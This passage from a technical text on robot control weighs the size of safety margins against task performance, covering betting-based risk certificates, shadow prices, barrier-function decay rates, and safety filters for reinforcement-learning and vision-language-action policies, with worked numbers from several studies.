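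Suppose the pressing robot tests candidates of 2 and 3 newtons, and during the first 62 steps one error is 2.5 newtons and the rest are below 2. The 3-newton candidate gets its certificate at step 62, but the 2-newton candidate has a capital of only 10.8 and needs another 13 steps with errors below 2 newtons.

A larger bet can be faster but is more fragile. At the largest stake the method permits, the capital grows by 11% per clean step and reaches 20 after 29 steps, but a single excessive loss reduces it to zero. With the 5% bet, some capital remains after such losses, but it tends to shrink if the true risk is above about 7.5%. A candidate with a risk of 9% may therefore never get a certificate, even though its risk is below the 10% threshold. Trakas and colleagues run bets of several sizes in parallel and average their capital.

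The 5% limit on false certificates holds however often the controller checks the capital, so the controller can stop testing as soon as the capital reaches 20. An ordinary significance test repeated after every step would exceed its stated false positive rate. Testing several candidate margins does not increase the probability of a false certificate either, because any loss that exceeds a large margin also exceeds every smaller one.

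The errors do not have to be independent or exchangeable, which matters most for a robot that learns while it works. Each bet concerns only the next loss, given the current state, the chosen action and the history. The test therefore stays valid when the controller changes its margin, even though this changes the data.

### From a past certificate to the next action

A certificate is evidence that a candidate's risk was below the threshold at some step during the test. It doesn't identify the step, and the risk may have risen since. In Trakas and colleagues' simulation of daily stock losses, one margin got its certificate on day 725, when its risk was below the threshold, but its risk later rose above the threshold again.

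The controller therefore needs an upper bound on how much the risk can have increased since the test, given the changes in the robot's state, its action and the disturbance. If the permitted risk is 30% and the test threshold is 25%, the controller may use the certified margin only while this bound is at most 5 percentage points. It picks the smallest candidate margin that meets this condition. If none does, it returns to the full margin.

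Certificates can expire quickly. In the main simulations, a change in the disturbance's distribution could raise the risk by up to 0.05 percentage points per step. With the simplest bound, this increase alone uses up the 5-point allowance 100 steps after a test begins. The controller therefore starts new tests at regular intervals, for example every 50 steps, and divides the permitted probability of a false certificate among them.

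### The maze trial

Trakas and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot in a 9 by 9 metre maze with walls and cones. At each step, a random disturbance moved the robot by up to 1 centimetre, so the full margin was 1 centimetre. The permitted risk was 30% per step, and the theory allowed a 20% chance that a run would exceed this risk at any point. They ran each method 200 times. The table gives results for the 25% test threshold, with new tests every 50 steps.

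| Method | Average margin, as a share of the full margin | Average time to the goal | Steps that broke the barrier condition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No safety filter | – | 42.2 s | 55.7% |
| Filter with zero margin | 0% | 48.7 s | 24.9% |
| Quantile tracking | 50% | 51.2 s | 8.0% |
| Certified margin, detailed risk bound | 52% | 51.3 s | 7.4% |
| Certified margin, simple risk bound | 97% | 54.4 s | 0.1% |
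| Filter with full margin | 100% | 54.4 s | 0.0% |

The difference between the two certified versions comes from their bounds on how much the risk can have increased. The detailed bound uses the fact that the disturbance was equally likely to push the robot in any direction. Near a flat wall, even a 1-centimetre push exceeds a half-size margin only if it points within 60 degrees of straight towards the wall, as a third of all directions do. A change in the distribution therefore adds much less risk than the simple bound assumes, so certificates based on the detailed bound last longer.

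A robot can break the barrier condition without hitting an obstacle. The condition allowed h to fall by at most 25% per step, and h can fall faster than that while remaining positive. For example, a robot pressing with 80 newtons under a decay rate of 0.2 breaks the condition if its force rises to 85 newtons in one step, although that is still 15 newtons below its limit. The maze robot's h also subtracted its braking distance, which left more room. Every run with a certified margin reached the goal without touching an obstacle.

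Quantile tracking, which raises the margin after a miss and lowers it otherwise, had almost the same average results as the certified margin, but its risk exceeded 30% at some point in 65.5% of runs. Adaptive conformal inference exceeded that level in 99.5% of runs, and the certified margin in none of its 200. Trakas and colleagues could check the risk at each moment because they knew the simulated disturbance's full distribution, which they did not give to the controller.

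However, a permitted risk of 30% per step provides almost no guarantee for a whole run. The method's bound on the probability of leaving the safe set reaches 100% after 12 steps, while a run takes more than 250. The bound is pessimistic because it counts every excessive loss as an exit.

Keeping the chance of any excessive loss in 250 steps to about 10% would require a permitted risk of about 0.04% per step. Certifying that level would take about 7,500 clean steps, even with the largest bet, a 5% chance of a false certificate and no allowance for later increases in risk. The maze robot makes five decisions per second, so those steps would take 25 minutes of driving, while the trip itself takes less than a minute.

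### Assumptions behind the certificate

To use the method, engineers must already know a worst-case margin that covers every possible loss and always leaves the controller at least one permitted action. They can then replace it with a smaller one.

They must also know how quickly the risk can rise as the state, the action and the disturbance change. In the maze, they derived this from the obstacles' shapes, the disturbance's maximum size, its random direction and a limit on how fast its distribution could change. These assumptions held by design because the simulation contained no other model error, but someone would have to justify each of them on a real robot.

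Trakas and colleagues also tested cases where this information is less favourable or missing, using a 20% test threshold and a risk bound of intermediate detail. When the distribution could change ten times as fast, the robot used the full margin almost all the time, so the certificates gave almost no benefit. When the controller did not account for possible increases in risk, it exceeded the permitted risk in up to 5.5% of runs with the slower changes and 12% with the faster ones.

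The whole-run bound holds only if the robot starts inside the safe set. The method also treats the measured state as exact, so a constant sensor error needs a separate margin.

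## How margin size trades task performance against violations

A designer can measure how often a margin fails, but still has to decide how many failures to accept. That depends on how much the margin reduces task performance and how much harm a violation does. In the maze trial, the full margin made trips about 12% longer than a zero margin. That increase is easier to justify if a violation wrecks the robot than if it only scratches the paint.

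### The price of a small margin

Suppose a polishing task would go best at 110 newtons, and any lower force F costs (110 − F)²/20 units of quality per step. The limit keeps the robot at 100 newtons, where the cost is 5. A margin of m newtons moves it to 100 − m and raises the cost by

((10 + m)² − 10²)/20 = m + m²/20

For a small margin the first term dominates, so each newton costs about 1 unit per step.

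This rate is the limit's *Lagrange multiplier*, written λ here. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, derives it for controllers that choose many quantities at once. Let f(x) be the cost to minimise and g(x) ≤ 0 the limit. At the best permitted point, the direction that lowers f fastest must point straight across the limit, because otherwise the controller could slide along the limit and lower f further. In symbols, ∇f = −λ∇g, where ∇ is the gradient and λ is at least zero. Moving the limit inward by a small m shifts the best point by some amount d, with ∇g·d = −m. The cost then rises by

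∇f·d = −λ∇g·d = λm

The designer therefore doesn't need to know how the best point moves. The multiplier λ is also called a *shadow price*. If the cost is in dollars and the limit in newtons, λ is in dollars per newton.

A limit that the best solution does not reach has a multiplier of zero. For example, the line-following task needs only 5 newtons of force, so a margin below the 100-newton limit does not reduce performance until the margin is very large. When a problem has several limits, the estimated losses from their margins add up, so a designer improves performance most by shrinking the margins on the limits with the largest multipliers.

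The estimate holds only for small changes. In the polishing example, a 10-newton margin causes a performance loss of 15 units instead of the predicted 10. The estimate never exceeds the true loss if the objective being minimized and the limits are convex, because each further newton of margin then reduces performance by at least as much as the last. Lee warns that the estimate can also fail when the change makes another limit binding, or when the solver has found only a local optimum.

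A learned policy seldom comes with a multiplier. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) instead bounds the total reward that a filter can cost by

√2 · d · A · √δ / (1 − d)²

Here d is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards, and A is the largest difference in value between any action and the policy's average action. δ measures how much the filter changes the policy. It is the largest Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the filtered and unfiltered actions. With d = 0.99, A = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 1,400. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100, so the bound is not informative. A projection filter can even make the bound infinite, because δ is infinite when the original policy spreads its actions continuously and the filter moves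 many of them onto a single point.

### The margin with the lowest expected cost

Let H be the harm of one violation, in the same units as task performance. The expected cost per step is then

λm + H · P(w > m)

A slightly larger margin costs λ per newton and prevents the violations whose errors fall just above m. The best margin is where these two effects balance. If w is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, this means

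λ = (H/σ) · φ(m/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Solving for the margin gives

m = σ √(2 ln(H / (λσ√(2π))))

With a loss of 1 unit per newton, an error of 1 newton and a harm of 100, the best margin is 2.7 newtons, which leaves violations on 0.33% of steps, about one in 300. Raising the harm to 1,000 increases the best margin to 3.5 newtons and reduces violations to 0.027% of steps, about one in 3,700.

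| Margin | Lost performance | Total cost if harm is 100 | Total cost if harm is 1,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 N | 0 | 50.0 | 500 |
| 1 N | 1 | 16.9 | 160 |
| 2 N | 2 | 4.3 | 24.8 |
| 2.7 N | 2.7 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| 3.5 N | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| 5 N | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Making the harm ten times larger raises the best margin by only about three quarters of a newton, because the tail of the normal distribution shrinks so fast. When the harm is 100, a margin 1 newton below the best value adds 3.0 units to the total, while a margin 1 newton above it adds 0.7. A designer who is unsure of the figures should therefore lean toward a larger margin.

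The best margin also depends on how often the robot acts. If it acts ten times as often for the same hourly reward, each newton adds a tenth as much reward per step. The best margin then rises from 2.7 to 3.5 newtons, provided that the errors are still independent from step to step.

Control Global's *Risky Business*, an article on running hydrocarbon plants, applies the same reasoning. It states that there is an optimum percentage of limit violations and that the best margin is never six standard deviations. By the formula, six would be best if the harm from a violation were about 165 million times the performance lost to each standard deviation of margin. "Never" may be a fair rule for fuel that misses its specification, but the harm from a release that kills people could easily exceed that ratio.

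Better control lowers the total cost. If the robot's error falls from 1 newton to 0.5, the best margin for a harm of 100 falls to 1.5 newtons and the total cost falls from 3.0 to 1.6. An article from AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives the advice as "Narrow the variance, shift the target". But control specialists, according to the article, concentrate on the variance while someone else is responsible for the target. For the pressing robot, shifting the target by reducing the margin matters more, because if the margin stays the same after the error halves, the total cost falls only to 2.7.

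### When the tail is heavier than normal

The formula assumes normally distributed errors. The next table repeats the calculation under other assumptions, all with a standard deviation of 1 newton. In the last row, the designer knows only the mean and standard deviation, and picks the margin with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution that Cantelli's inequality allows.

| Assumption about w | Best margin, harm 100 | Violation rate | Best margin, harm 1,000 | Violation rate |
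|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 2.7 N | 0.33% | 3.5 N | 0.027% |
| Laplace | 3.0 N | 0.71% | 4.6 N | 0.071% |
| Mean and standard deviation only | 5.7 N | up to 3.0% | 12.5 N | up to 0.6% |

Mistaking a Laplace error for a normal one hardly matters when the harm is 100. When the harm is 1,000, the same mistake would lead the designer to choose a margin of 3.5 newtons instead of 4.6 and get violations on 0.37% of steps, about 14 times the rate the designer expected.

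Rare large errors can make the best margin jump as the harm from a violation increases. Suppose the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1 newton, but the tool also slips on 0.5% of steps, which adds 20 newtons. If each violation does 1,000 units of harm, slips cause an average loss of 5 units per step, while a margin large enough to cover them would cause a loss of about 20, so it is better to accept the slips. Once the harm passes roughly 3,700, covering them becomes better, and the best margin jumps from about 4 newtons to 22. Someone with only a rough idea of the harm could defend either margin.

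### Harm without an agreed price

If the controller itself is free to trade reward against harm, a fixed penalty per violation can favor large violations. Suppose each newton adds 1 unit of reward and each violation subtracts 100. A robot that presses with 250 newtons gains 150 extra units on every step and loses 100, so it scores higher than one that respects the limit. The 2.7-newton margin is the best choice only among forces near the limit. The controller therefore still needs the limit as a constraint, and the penalty should be used only to choose the margin.

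This problem is smaller if harm grows with the size of the violation. Suppose every newton above the limit does k units of harm. A slightly larger margin then reduces the excess by the same amount on every step that still violates the limit, which saves k · P(w > m) per newton. The best margin satisfies

P(w > m) = λ/k

With λ = 1 and k = 100, violations should happen on 1% of steps, whatever the error distribution. This is a chance constraint with ε = λ/k.

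Any margin implies a number for the harm of a death or serious injury, even if the designer refuses to assign one. Under the normal formula, a 5-newton margin is best if the harm from a violation is about 670,000 times the harm from the performance lost per newton of margin. A margin that allows a 0.1% violation rate implies a ratio of only about 300. Calculating the ratio can expose a margin whose implied trade-off nobody would defend, but the result depends heavily on the tail of the error distribution. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, the same 5-newton margin implies a ratio of about 1,700.

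The trade-off that a margin implies between output and harm also doesn't justify the margin. The people who would be hurt may not be the ones who benefit from faster polishing, and adding the harm and the benefit together hides that. A designer who thinks no gain in output could compensate for a death can fix the permitted violation rate first. The multiplier then only measures how much output is lost through that decision.

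### Thresholds

Performance often does not fall gradually as the margin grows, although the term λm assumes that it does. Consider a robot 0.6 metres wide driving along a corridor 1.0 metre wide. When centred, it has 0.2 metres of free space on each side. With a margin of 0.1 metres a side it can still drift a little, and with 0.2 metres it can travel only along the centre line. At 0.21 metres no permitted path exists, so it must stop or take a detour. The best path runs down the middle and touches neither limit while the margin is below 0.2 metres, so its multipliers are zero and the formula predicts no loss from increasing the margin, even just before the route becomes impassable.

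If the robot's position error has a standard deviation of 0.08 metres, a margin of three standard deviations is 0.24 metres, which blocks the corridor. Cutting the margin to 0.2 metres would reopen the corridor but increase the risk. Driving more slowly or fitting a better sensor might reduce the error enough to keep the corridor open with a margin of three standard deviations.

Barrier filters have a similar threshold. *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (2026) calculates it by finding, for each state in the safe set, the largest amount by which any action can satisfy the barrier condition. The smallest of these amounts is the threshold, and any barrier margin below it leaves at least one permitted action in every state in the set.

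A larger margin may even cause more violations, if it makes the planner's problem too hard to solve. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes a planner that must end every plan in a state that a learned function rates as safe. In 72 of the 83 runs that failed in one test, the planner first failed to meet this requirement while the system was still inside the safe set, and the violation came later. A stricter requirement would be even harder to meet, so the paper warns that tightening it could be counterproductive.

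### A sweep of decay rates on a robot arm

The decay rate of a barrier condition sets a similar trade-off, which Ravula and Ramesh (2026) measured on a simulated seven-joint arm in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*. The arm had to bring its hand within 10 millimetres of a target without touching a cylindrical obstacle. Its planner works on a *latent* description of the arm, seven numbers from which a neural network reconstructs the joint angles and hand position. At each iteration, the planner steps toward the target, ignoring the obstacle. If that step breaks the barrier condition, the planner adds a correction in the direction that raises the learned barrier function fastest.

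They tested 21 decay rates from 0 to 1, with 500 scenarios for each. A separate geometric simulator checked every finished plan for collisions, so the learned barrier did not grade its own work. These are some of the results for an obstacle in a fixed position:

| Decay rate | Reached the goal | No collision | Both | Steps corrected |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 56.4% | 88.2% | 46.8% | 90.8% |
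| 0.05 | 86.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 67.0% |
| 0.10 | 88.2% | 85.0% | 74.4% | 52.3% |
| 0.20 | 91.4% | 82.0% | 75.6% | 37.9% |
| 0.30 | 92.2% | 75.8% | 71.0% | 31.7% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 58.4% | 58.0% | 19.7% |

At a rate of 0, 41.4% of plans avoided the obstacle but never reached the goal. At a rate of 1, almost every plan reached the goal, but 41.0% of all plans hit the obstacle on the way. These two settings would look fairly similar if compared only by success rate.

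The best success rate, 75.6% at 0.20, is barely higher than the 74.4% at 0.05. With 500 scenarios, each figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance. The collision rates differ more, at 18.0% for 0.20 and 13.0% for 0.05. Choosing the setting with the most successes treats a collision as no worse than stopping short. If a collision is more than about 1.2 times as bad, 0.05 is the better setting. Lowering it to 0 makes sense only if a collision is at least 24 times as bad as stopping short, because it prevents few further collisions and leaves many more plans stuck.

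In theory, the barrier prevents every collision at any of these rates if the plan starts in the safe set. Yet 11.8% of plans collided even at a rate of 0, where the barrier value is not allowed to fall. The learned function can misplace the obstacle's boundary. The correction also assumes that the barrier changes linearly, and the planner caps the correction's size without rechecking the result, so the corrected step may still violate the condition. A step that looks safe in the latent representation can also become an unsafe movement when the network reconstructs the joint angles. A low decay rate partly works as a margin because it keeps the plan away from the edge of the safe set, where such errors do the most damage. Higher rates permit larger steps, for which the linear correction is less accurate.

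A barrier trained on four obstacle positions did better, with 83.8% success at a rate of 0.10. Ravula and Ramesh suggest that the variety gave it a smoother shape. The general barrier, for obstacles of random position, height and radius, reached only 33.0% success, at a rate of 0.05. Most of its failures were collisions, since 39.8% of plans avoided the obstacle.

They give two reasons. First, 15,000 training scenarios were too few for so many kinds of obstacle. Second, the training steps came from a planner that ignored obstacles, whereas the corrected planner visits different states. Calibrated margins have the same circular dependence between controller and data. Retraining on the corrected planner's own steps would test the second explanation, but they leave that to future work. During planning, the average barrier value before correction was −0.28, well outside the safe set. From there,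 a decay rate of 0.05 requires very little recovery, since the next value need only be at least −0.265.

### A microgrid study that measured only cost

In *Real-time Operation Optimization of Microgrids with Battery Energy Storage System* (Lyu, Jia and Xu, 2021), the margin protects the battery and generators of a small power network with solar panels. One controller plans two hours ahead with tightened limits. A second then follows that plan under the original limits as sunshine and demand become known. The battery's charge must stay between 20% and 90%, and tightening each limit by 5% of its value restricts the plan to between 21% and 85.5%. In one simulation, the plan put the charge at 21% at noon and the actual charge was 20.01%, so the forecast error used up almost all of the margin.

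This proportional rule leaves a margin of 1 percentage point at the lower limit and 4.5 at the upper limit, even though the same forecast error changes the charge by a similar amount at either end. The lower margin may therefore be too small, or the upper one larger than necessary.

Over 365 simulated days, operating costs were between 2.8% and 8.6% higher than with perfect foresight. Lyu and his co-authors then took the worst day and varied the tightening of the battery limits from 1% to 9%, along with that of the generator limits. The extra cost stayed below 10% in every case, so margins seem to add little cost in this network, at least on that day. But the sweep doesn't include violation rates, so it can't show whether 1% was already enough or 9% was still too little. The extra cost also includes the effect of imperfect forecasts, which would remain even with no margin.

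### Margins that shrink during learning

A learner is least certain at the start, so a margin that suits its first attempts will later be too large. In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, Zuo, Wang and He (2026) study a margin that shrinks on a fixed schedule. Their setting is the constrained Markov decision process, in which a learner maximises its expected reward while keeping the expected total of another quantity above a threshold. They add up the shortfalls across episodes without letting good episodes cancel bad ones. If one episode misses the threshold by 2 and the next exceeds it by 2, the total violation is 2. They count lost reward the same way.

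The analysis also bounds how much reward is lost by adding a margin m. Suppose some safe policy exceeds the threshold by a gap G, while the best permitted policy only just meets it. Using the safe policy in a fraction m/G of episodes and the best one in the rest exceeds the threshold by m on average. If an episode's reward is between 0 and R, this lowers the average reward by at most Rm/G, or R/G per unit of margin. The loss can therefore be large when even the safest policy exceeds the threshold by only a little.

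The margin in episode t is proportional to t^(−1/6), apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor. The learner's errors shrink at least that fast, so if the constant of proportionality is large enough, the margin eventually covers them and violations stop. The total violation then stays nearly constant as learning continues. A margin that shrank faster could fall below the errors again. A constant margin would reduce the reward by the same amount in every episode, so the total loss would grow in proportion to the number of episodes, T. With the shrinking margin, the loss grows as T^(5/6).

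The margin still shrinks slowly, halving only when the number of episodes grows about 64-fold. Other methods limit lost reward to about √T, but their violations also grow as √T, and their guarantees apply to an average of the policies tried instead of the latest one.

The schedule's constant is also far too large for practical use. Zuo and colleagues tested the algorithm on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode, and divided the theoretical margin by 100,000. Without this scaling, the margin would still be above 4,000 after all 80,000 episodes, even though the constrained total can never exceed 5. The scaled version kept violations near zero, while those of two other algorithms kept growing. With a fixed threshold, it lost slightly more reward than the better of the two. When they varied the scaling factor, larger margins again led to fewer violations and more lost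 reward. These results support shrinking the margin over time, but they don't test the theorem, which requires the unscaled margin.

### Measuring the trade-off

A fair test changes only the margin. If engineers retrain the policy for each margin, the results mix the effect of the margin with differences between training runs. Engineers may retrain in practice, but they should then report separately how the margin affects a fixed policy.

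Tests that compare margins should also use the same disturbances. Suppose engineers compare margins of 2.5 and 2.7 newtons on the pressing robot over 1,000 steps each, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 newton. The expected numbers of violations are 6.2 and 3.5. If each test draws its own random errors, there is about a one in seven chance that the larger margin will have more violations. If both tests use the same 1,000 errors, the larger margin cannot have more, because every error above 2.7 is also above 2.5. In longer tasks the two robots soon reach different states, so this is no longer guaranteed, but sharing the disturbances usually still reduces the noise in the comparison.

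Studies need to report both performance and violations, and to use tests hard enough for violations to occur. *Mismatch-Aware Adaptive Constraint Tightening for Bicycle-Model Trajectory Optimization* (Lyu and Liu, 2026) compares a fixed margin for a car with one proportional to the curvature of its path and the square of its speed. The planner assumes that tyres don't slip sideways. In 20 simulated combinations of speed and curvature, the car always left its permitted lane without a margin and never did with either kind. On average, the fixed margin was 119 centimetres larger than necessary, and the variable one 19 centimetres larger. Lyu and Liu had set both margins to cover the worst of the same 20 cases, so the test was certain to show no violations with either margin.

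In a second test, the controller could correct its path as it drove. The variable margin averaged 3.8 centimetres, compared with 5.8 for the fixed one, and both kept the car in its lane every time. A margin of zero did too, because the lane was wide enough that no margin was necessary, so the test could not show any trade-off. A third method, which estimated its margin during the drive, also kept the car in its lane every time. In the hardest case, however, its margin peaked at 4.1 centimetres while the car drifted by 5.3, a shortfall that could have caused a violation in a narrower lane.

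To compare two methods, engineers should match them on one measure and compare them on the other. Ravula and Ramesh also tested a collision classifier, a network that estimates the probability of a collision, at 35 settings. At one setting, the classifier reached the goal in 91.0% of scenarios, almost the same as the barrier's 91.4% at a decay rate of 0.20. At these settings, the classifier avoided collisions in 60.4% of scenarios and the barrier in 82.0%. This gap is stronger evidence for the barrier than its higher best success rate, 75.6% against 63.6%, because the success rate combines collisions with failures to reach the goal.

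When engineers test many settings, the best result also tends to overstate how well that setting performs, because part of its lead is luck. They can correct for this by choosing a setting on one group of scenarios and reporting its results on another. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) uses a formal validation step to choose its back-off, with probabilistic bounds on how well the real constraints will hold in operation.

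## Whether a safety filter must cost performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a safety filter does not make a learned policy perform worse if the policy trains with the filter in place. Robotics researchers often assume that adding a filter reduces performance.

The assumption that a safety filter must reduce performance has several sources. A policy trained without a filter has learned from a robot that carries out its commands. If the pressing robot's policy commands +30 newtons and the filter allows only +18, the robot ends up in a different state from the one that command would have produced in training. The policy may then propose the same unsafe action again, so the filter keeps overriding it and the robot can chatter at the edge of the safe set. If the filter is also used during training,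 it restricts what the learner can try. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can keep a robot with many joints from discovering new or efficient movements.

### The filter as part of the environment

In *reinforcement learning*, a policy learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Oh and colleagues put the filter between the learner and the robot. The learner proposes an action, the filter passes it on or replaces it, and the learner receives the reward for the action the robot carries out. The filter stays in place after training.

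Their theorem starts from a *perfect filter*, which replaces every unsafe proposed action with a safe one and leaves safe ones unchanged. An action is safe if every state it could lead to lies in the maximal safe set, the states from which staying safe forever is possible. For the pressing robot with errors of at most 2 newtons, an action u is safe if F + u is at most 98 newtons. At 80 newtons, a perfect filter must leave +18 unchanged, but it may replace +30 with +18, 0 or any other safe action.

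The theorem also assumes that every training episode starts in the maximal safe set, that the dynamics, the rewards and the filter stay the same over time, and that the learning algorithm converges on ordinary problems with bounded rewards. Under these conditions, the robot never breaks its limit during training, and the algorithm still converges. The learned policy and the filter together eventually earn as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the limit.

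Safety during training follows directly from the definition of the filter. Convergence carries over because, for the learner, the robot and its filter are just another environment with fixed rules. To prove that the result is also the best possible, let V(s) be the highest expected total reward from state s, with discount factor d. For policies that never break the limit,

V(s) = max [r(s, a) + d · E V(s′)]

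where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, E is the expected value and the maximum runs over the safe actions a. During filtered training, the maximum runs over all proposals, after the filter has dealt with them. Every filtered proposal is a safe action, and the learner can obtain any safe action by proposing it. Both maxima therefore cover the same actions, and the two equations are identical. Since d is less than 1, the equation has only one solution, so the highest achievable reward is the same in both cases.

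This also shows why the filter's choice of replacement does not affect the final result. If the filter replaces +30 with 0, the learner can find out that proposing +18 earns more. Training with the filter can also resolve the deadlock at the pillar, because the learner earns little by standing there and can learn to steer around it.

### Where the cost returns

The theorem compares the filtered policy with the best *safe* policy, which may be much worse than the best policy overall. In the polishing task from the previous section, quality is highest at 110 newtons. With errors of up to 2 newtons, the best safe policy plans for 98 newtons and loses 7.2 units of quality per step, ignoring the effect of the errors themselves. The limit accounts for 5 of those units and the worst-case margin for the other 2.2. The filter does not add to this loss or remove it.

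A perfect filter also requires exact knowledge of the errors. If the engineers can only show that errors stay below 4 newtons, their filter caps the planned force at 96 and the cost rises to 9.8 units. If they wrongly assume a bound of 1 newton, the filter permits a planned force of 99 and the actual force can reach 101. A barrier filter with a decay rate of 0.2 and a barrier margin of 2 newtons holds the average force at or below 90, where the cost is 20 units. The same proof applies to an overly cautious filter, but it shows only that the learner can reach the best policy the filter permits. More training cannot recover the performance lost to the excess caution.

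If the errors have no upper bound, as with a normal distribution, no action is safe in the theorem's sense, so the maximal safe set is empty and the theorem does not apply.

The other premises rule out some common situations. A pendulum that starts at 0.2 radians is outside the maximal safe set. Motor wear changes the dynamics, and recalibrating a margin during training changes the filter. Learning may still work in these cases, but the convergence proof no longer applies.

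The result is also asymptotic, so it doesn't bound how long learning takes or how much reward the robot loses while learning. Convergence proofs assume that the learner keeps trying enough different actions, and many cover only simple cases, such as a table with one value for each state and action. The neural networks that most robots use usually have no such proof.

### Tests on a simulated car

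Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive quickly along a circle inside a wall. They trained each method five times, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

One filter simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could stop safely. It had no violations in either task. Another filter relied on a neural network's estimate of how safe each state was. It had some violations, but fewer than either of two learning methods without a filter.

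Policies trained with either filter reached at least as high a final reward as unfiltered ones. On Circle, the simulating filter also led to faster learning and a higher final reward. The reward for speed pushes the car toward the wall, so an unfiltered learner crashes in many of its attempts, and losing that exploration was an advantage. The effect was weaker on Goal, where the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway.

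The unfiltered methods also discouraged violations, one by ending each episode at the first violation and the other by setting a limit on violations, so the results do not show how much reward the car could have collected by ignoring its limits. Training the emergency manoeuvre took another 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as many as the tasks, and the violation counts cover only the task training. Engineers can reuse the trained manoeuvre for several tasks if the car and the obstacles stay the same.

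### Training with a filter and running without one

Yang and colleagues use a filter during training so that the robot can do without it later. Their method, CBF-RL, projects each proposed action onto the set of actions that satisfy the barrier condition, and also lowers the reward for unsafe proposals. The penalty grows with how far a proposal violates the condition and how much the filter corrects it.

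They tested it on a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table gives success rates in 1,000 random environments.

| Training method | Filter kept after training | No filter after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Filter and safety penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

After the filter was removed, the policy trained with only a filter did worse than a policy trained without one. In filtered training, an unsafe proposal is not penalized if the filter replaces it with a good action, so the policy does not learn to avoid it. This result is compatible with the theorem of Oh and colleagues, which covers only the policy and the filter together.

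Most of the benefit without a filter came from the penalty. The difference between 92.7% and 91.9% is small enough to be due to chance. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances, the gap widened to 91.7% against 87.6%, so training with both the filter and the penalty may make the policy more robust.

Removing the filter raised the best policy's failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3% and eliminated the guarantee. Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound on h for short time steps, but it applies only to filtered actions. Without the filter, nothing checks the network's actions after training, and a low failure rate in tests doesn't show how the network will act in a new situation.

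Running without a filter can still make sense if the robot lacks the information that a filter needs. Yang and colleagues used barrier terms in training to teach a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to climb stairs without catching its toes. The position of each step was available in simulation, but the real robot climbed without seeing the stairs, so a filter would not have had the distance to the next step. The robot climbed steps 30 centimetres high, but stumbled on them when its policy was trained without the barrier terms. These were demonstrations, and Yang and colleagues give no failure rate.

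### Filters on vision-language-action models

A *vision-language-action model* is a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Engineers usually add filters to these models after training, and the theorem does not cover that case.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added a filter called AEGIS to π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. A separate vision-language model identifies the obstacle in the scene most likely to get in the way. The software locates this obstacle with depth cameras, then encloses the obstacle and the gripper in separate ellipsoids. AEGIS is a projection filter whose barrier function is based on the distance between the ellipsoids.

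To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues created SafeLIBERO from 16 tasks in an existing benchmark, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Each task has one version with an obstacle near the target object and another with an obstacle in the robot's path. The resulting 32 scenarios have 50 episodes each, for a total of 1,600.

When the policy controlled only the gripper's position, AEGIS raised the share of episodes without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9%, and task success from 50.9% to 68.1%. When the policy also controlled rotation, AEGIS raised the collision-free share from 17.1% to 68.9% and task success from 57.8% to 67.5%.

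Avoiding obstacles can help with the task because a collision often spoils it. An obstacle that the robot knocks over may hide or block the target, and the arm can get stuck against an obstacle. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) supports this explanation with results broken down by obstacle position. In one group of tasks, where the robot puts groceries in a basket, AEGIS raised success from 36.5% to 84.0% when the obstacle was near the target, but only from 71.0% to 76.5% when it was in the path. In one of these tasks, π0.5 alone hit the nearby obstacle in every episode and never succeeded, while with AEGIS it succeeded in 74% of episodes. There was room for improvement because π0.5 alone was far from the best safe policy in these scenes, which is the limit of what a filter can achieve.

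In the group of longest tasks, the filter did reduce success, from 54.3% to 46.3% when the policy also controlled rotation, although avoidance rose from 16.5% to 59.8%. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training data, such as unusual heights, where the policy behaves erratically. This has more chances to happen in longer tasks. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead trains the vision-language-action model for safety in a learned simulation of the world.

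### Correcting the plan instead of the next action

Two methods from 2026 are designed to keep the policy closer to situations covered in its training. Both use the fact that π0.5 produces a short sequence of future actions at a time.

English and colleagues intervene while the model is still producing that sequence. π0.5 starts with random numbers and refines them into actions over about ten rounds, a process called *flow matching*. After each round, the method predicts the gripper's path and makes the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition along the whole path. The next round starts from the corrected sequence, so the model can adapt the remaining actions to the detour. Collision avoidance reached 82.81%, compared with 77.85% for AEGIS, and task success reached 81.62%, compared with 68.13%. In the longest tasks, success rose from 43.75% to 76.75%.

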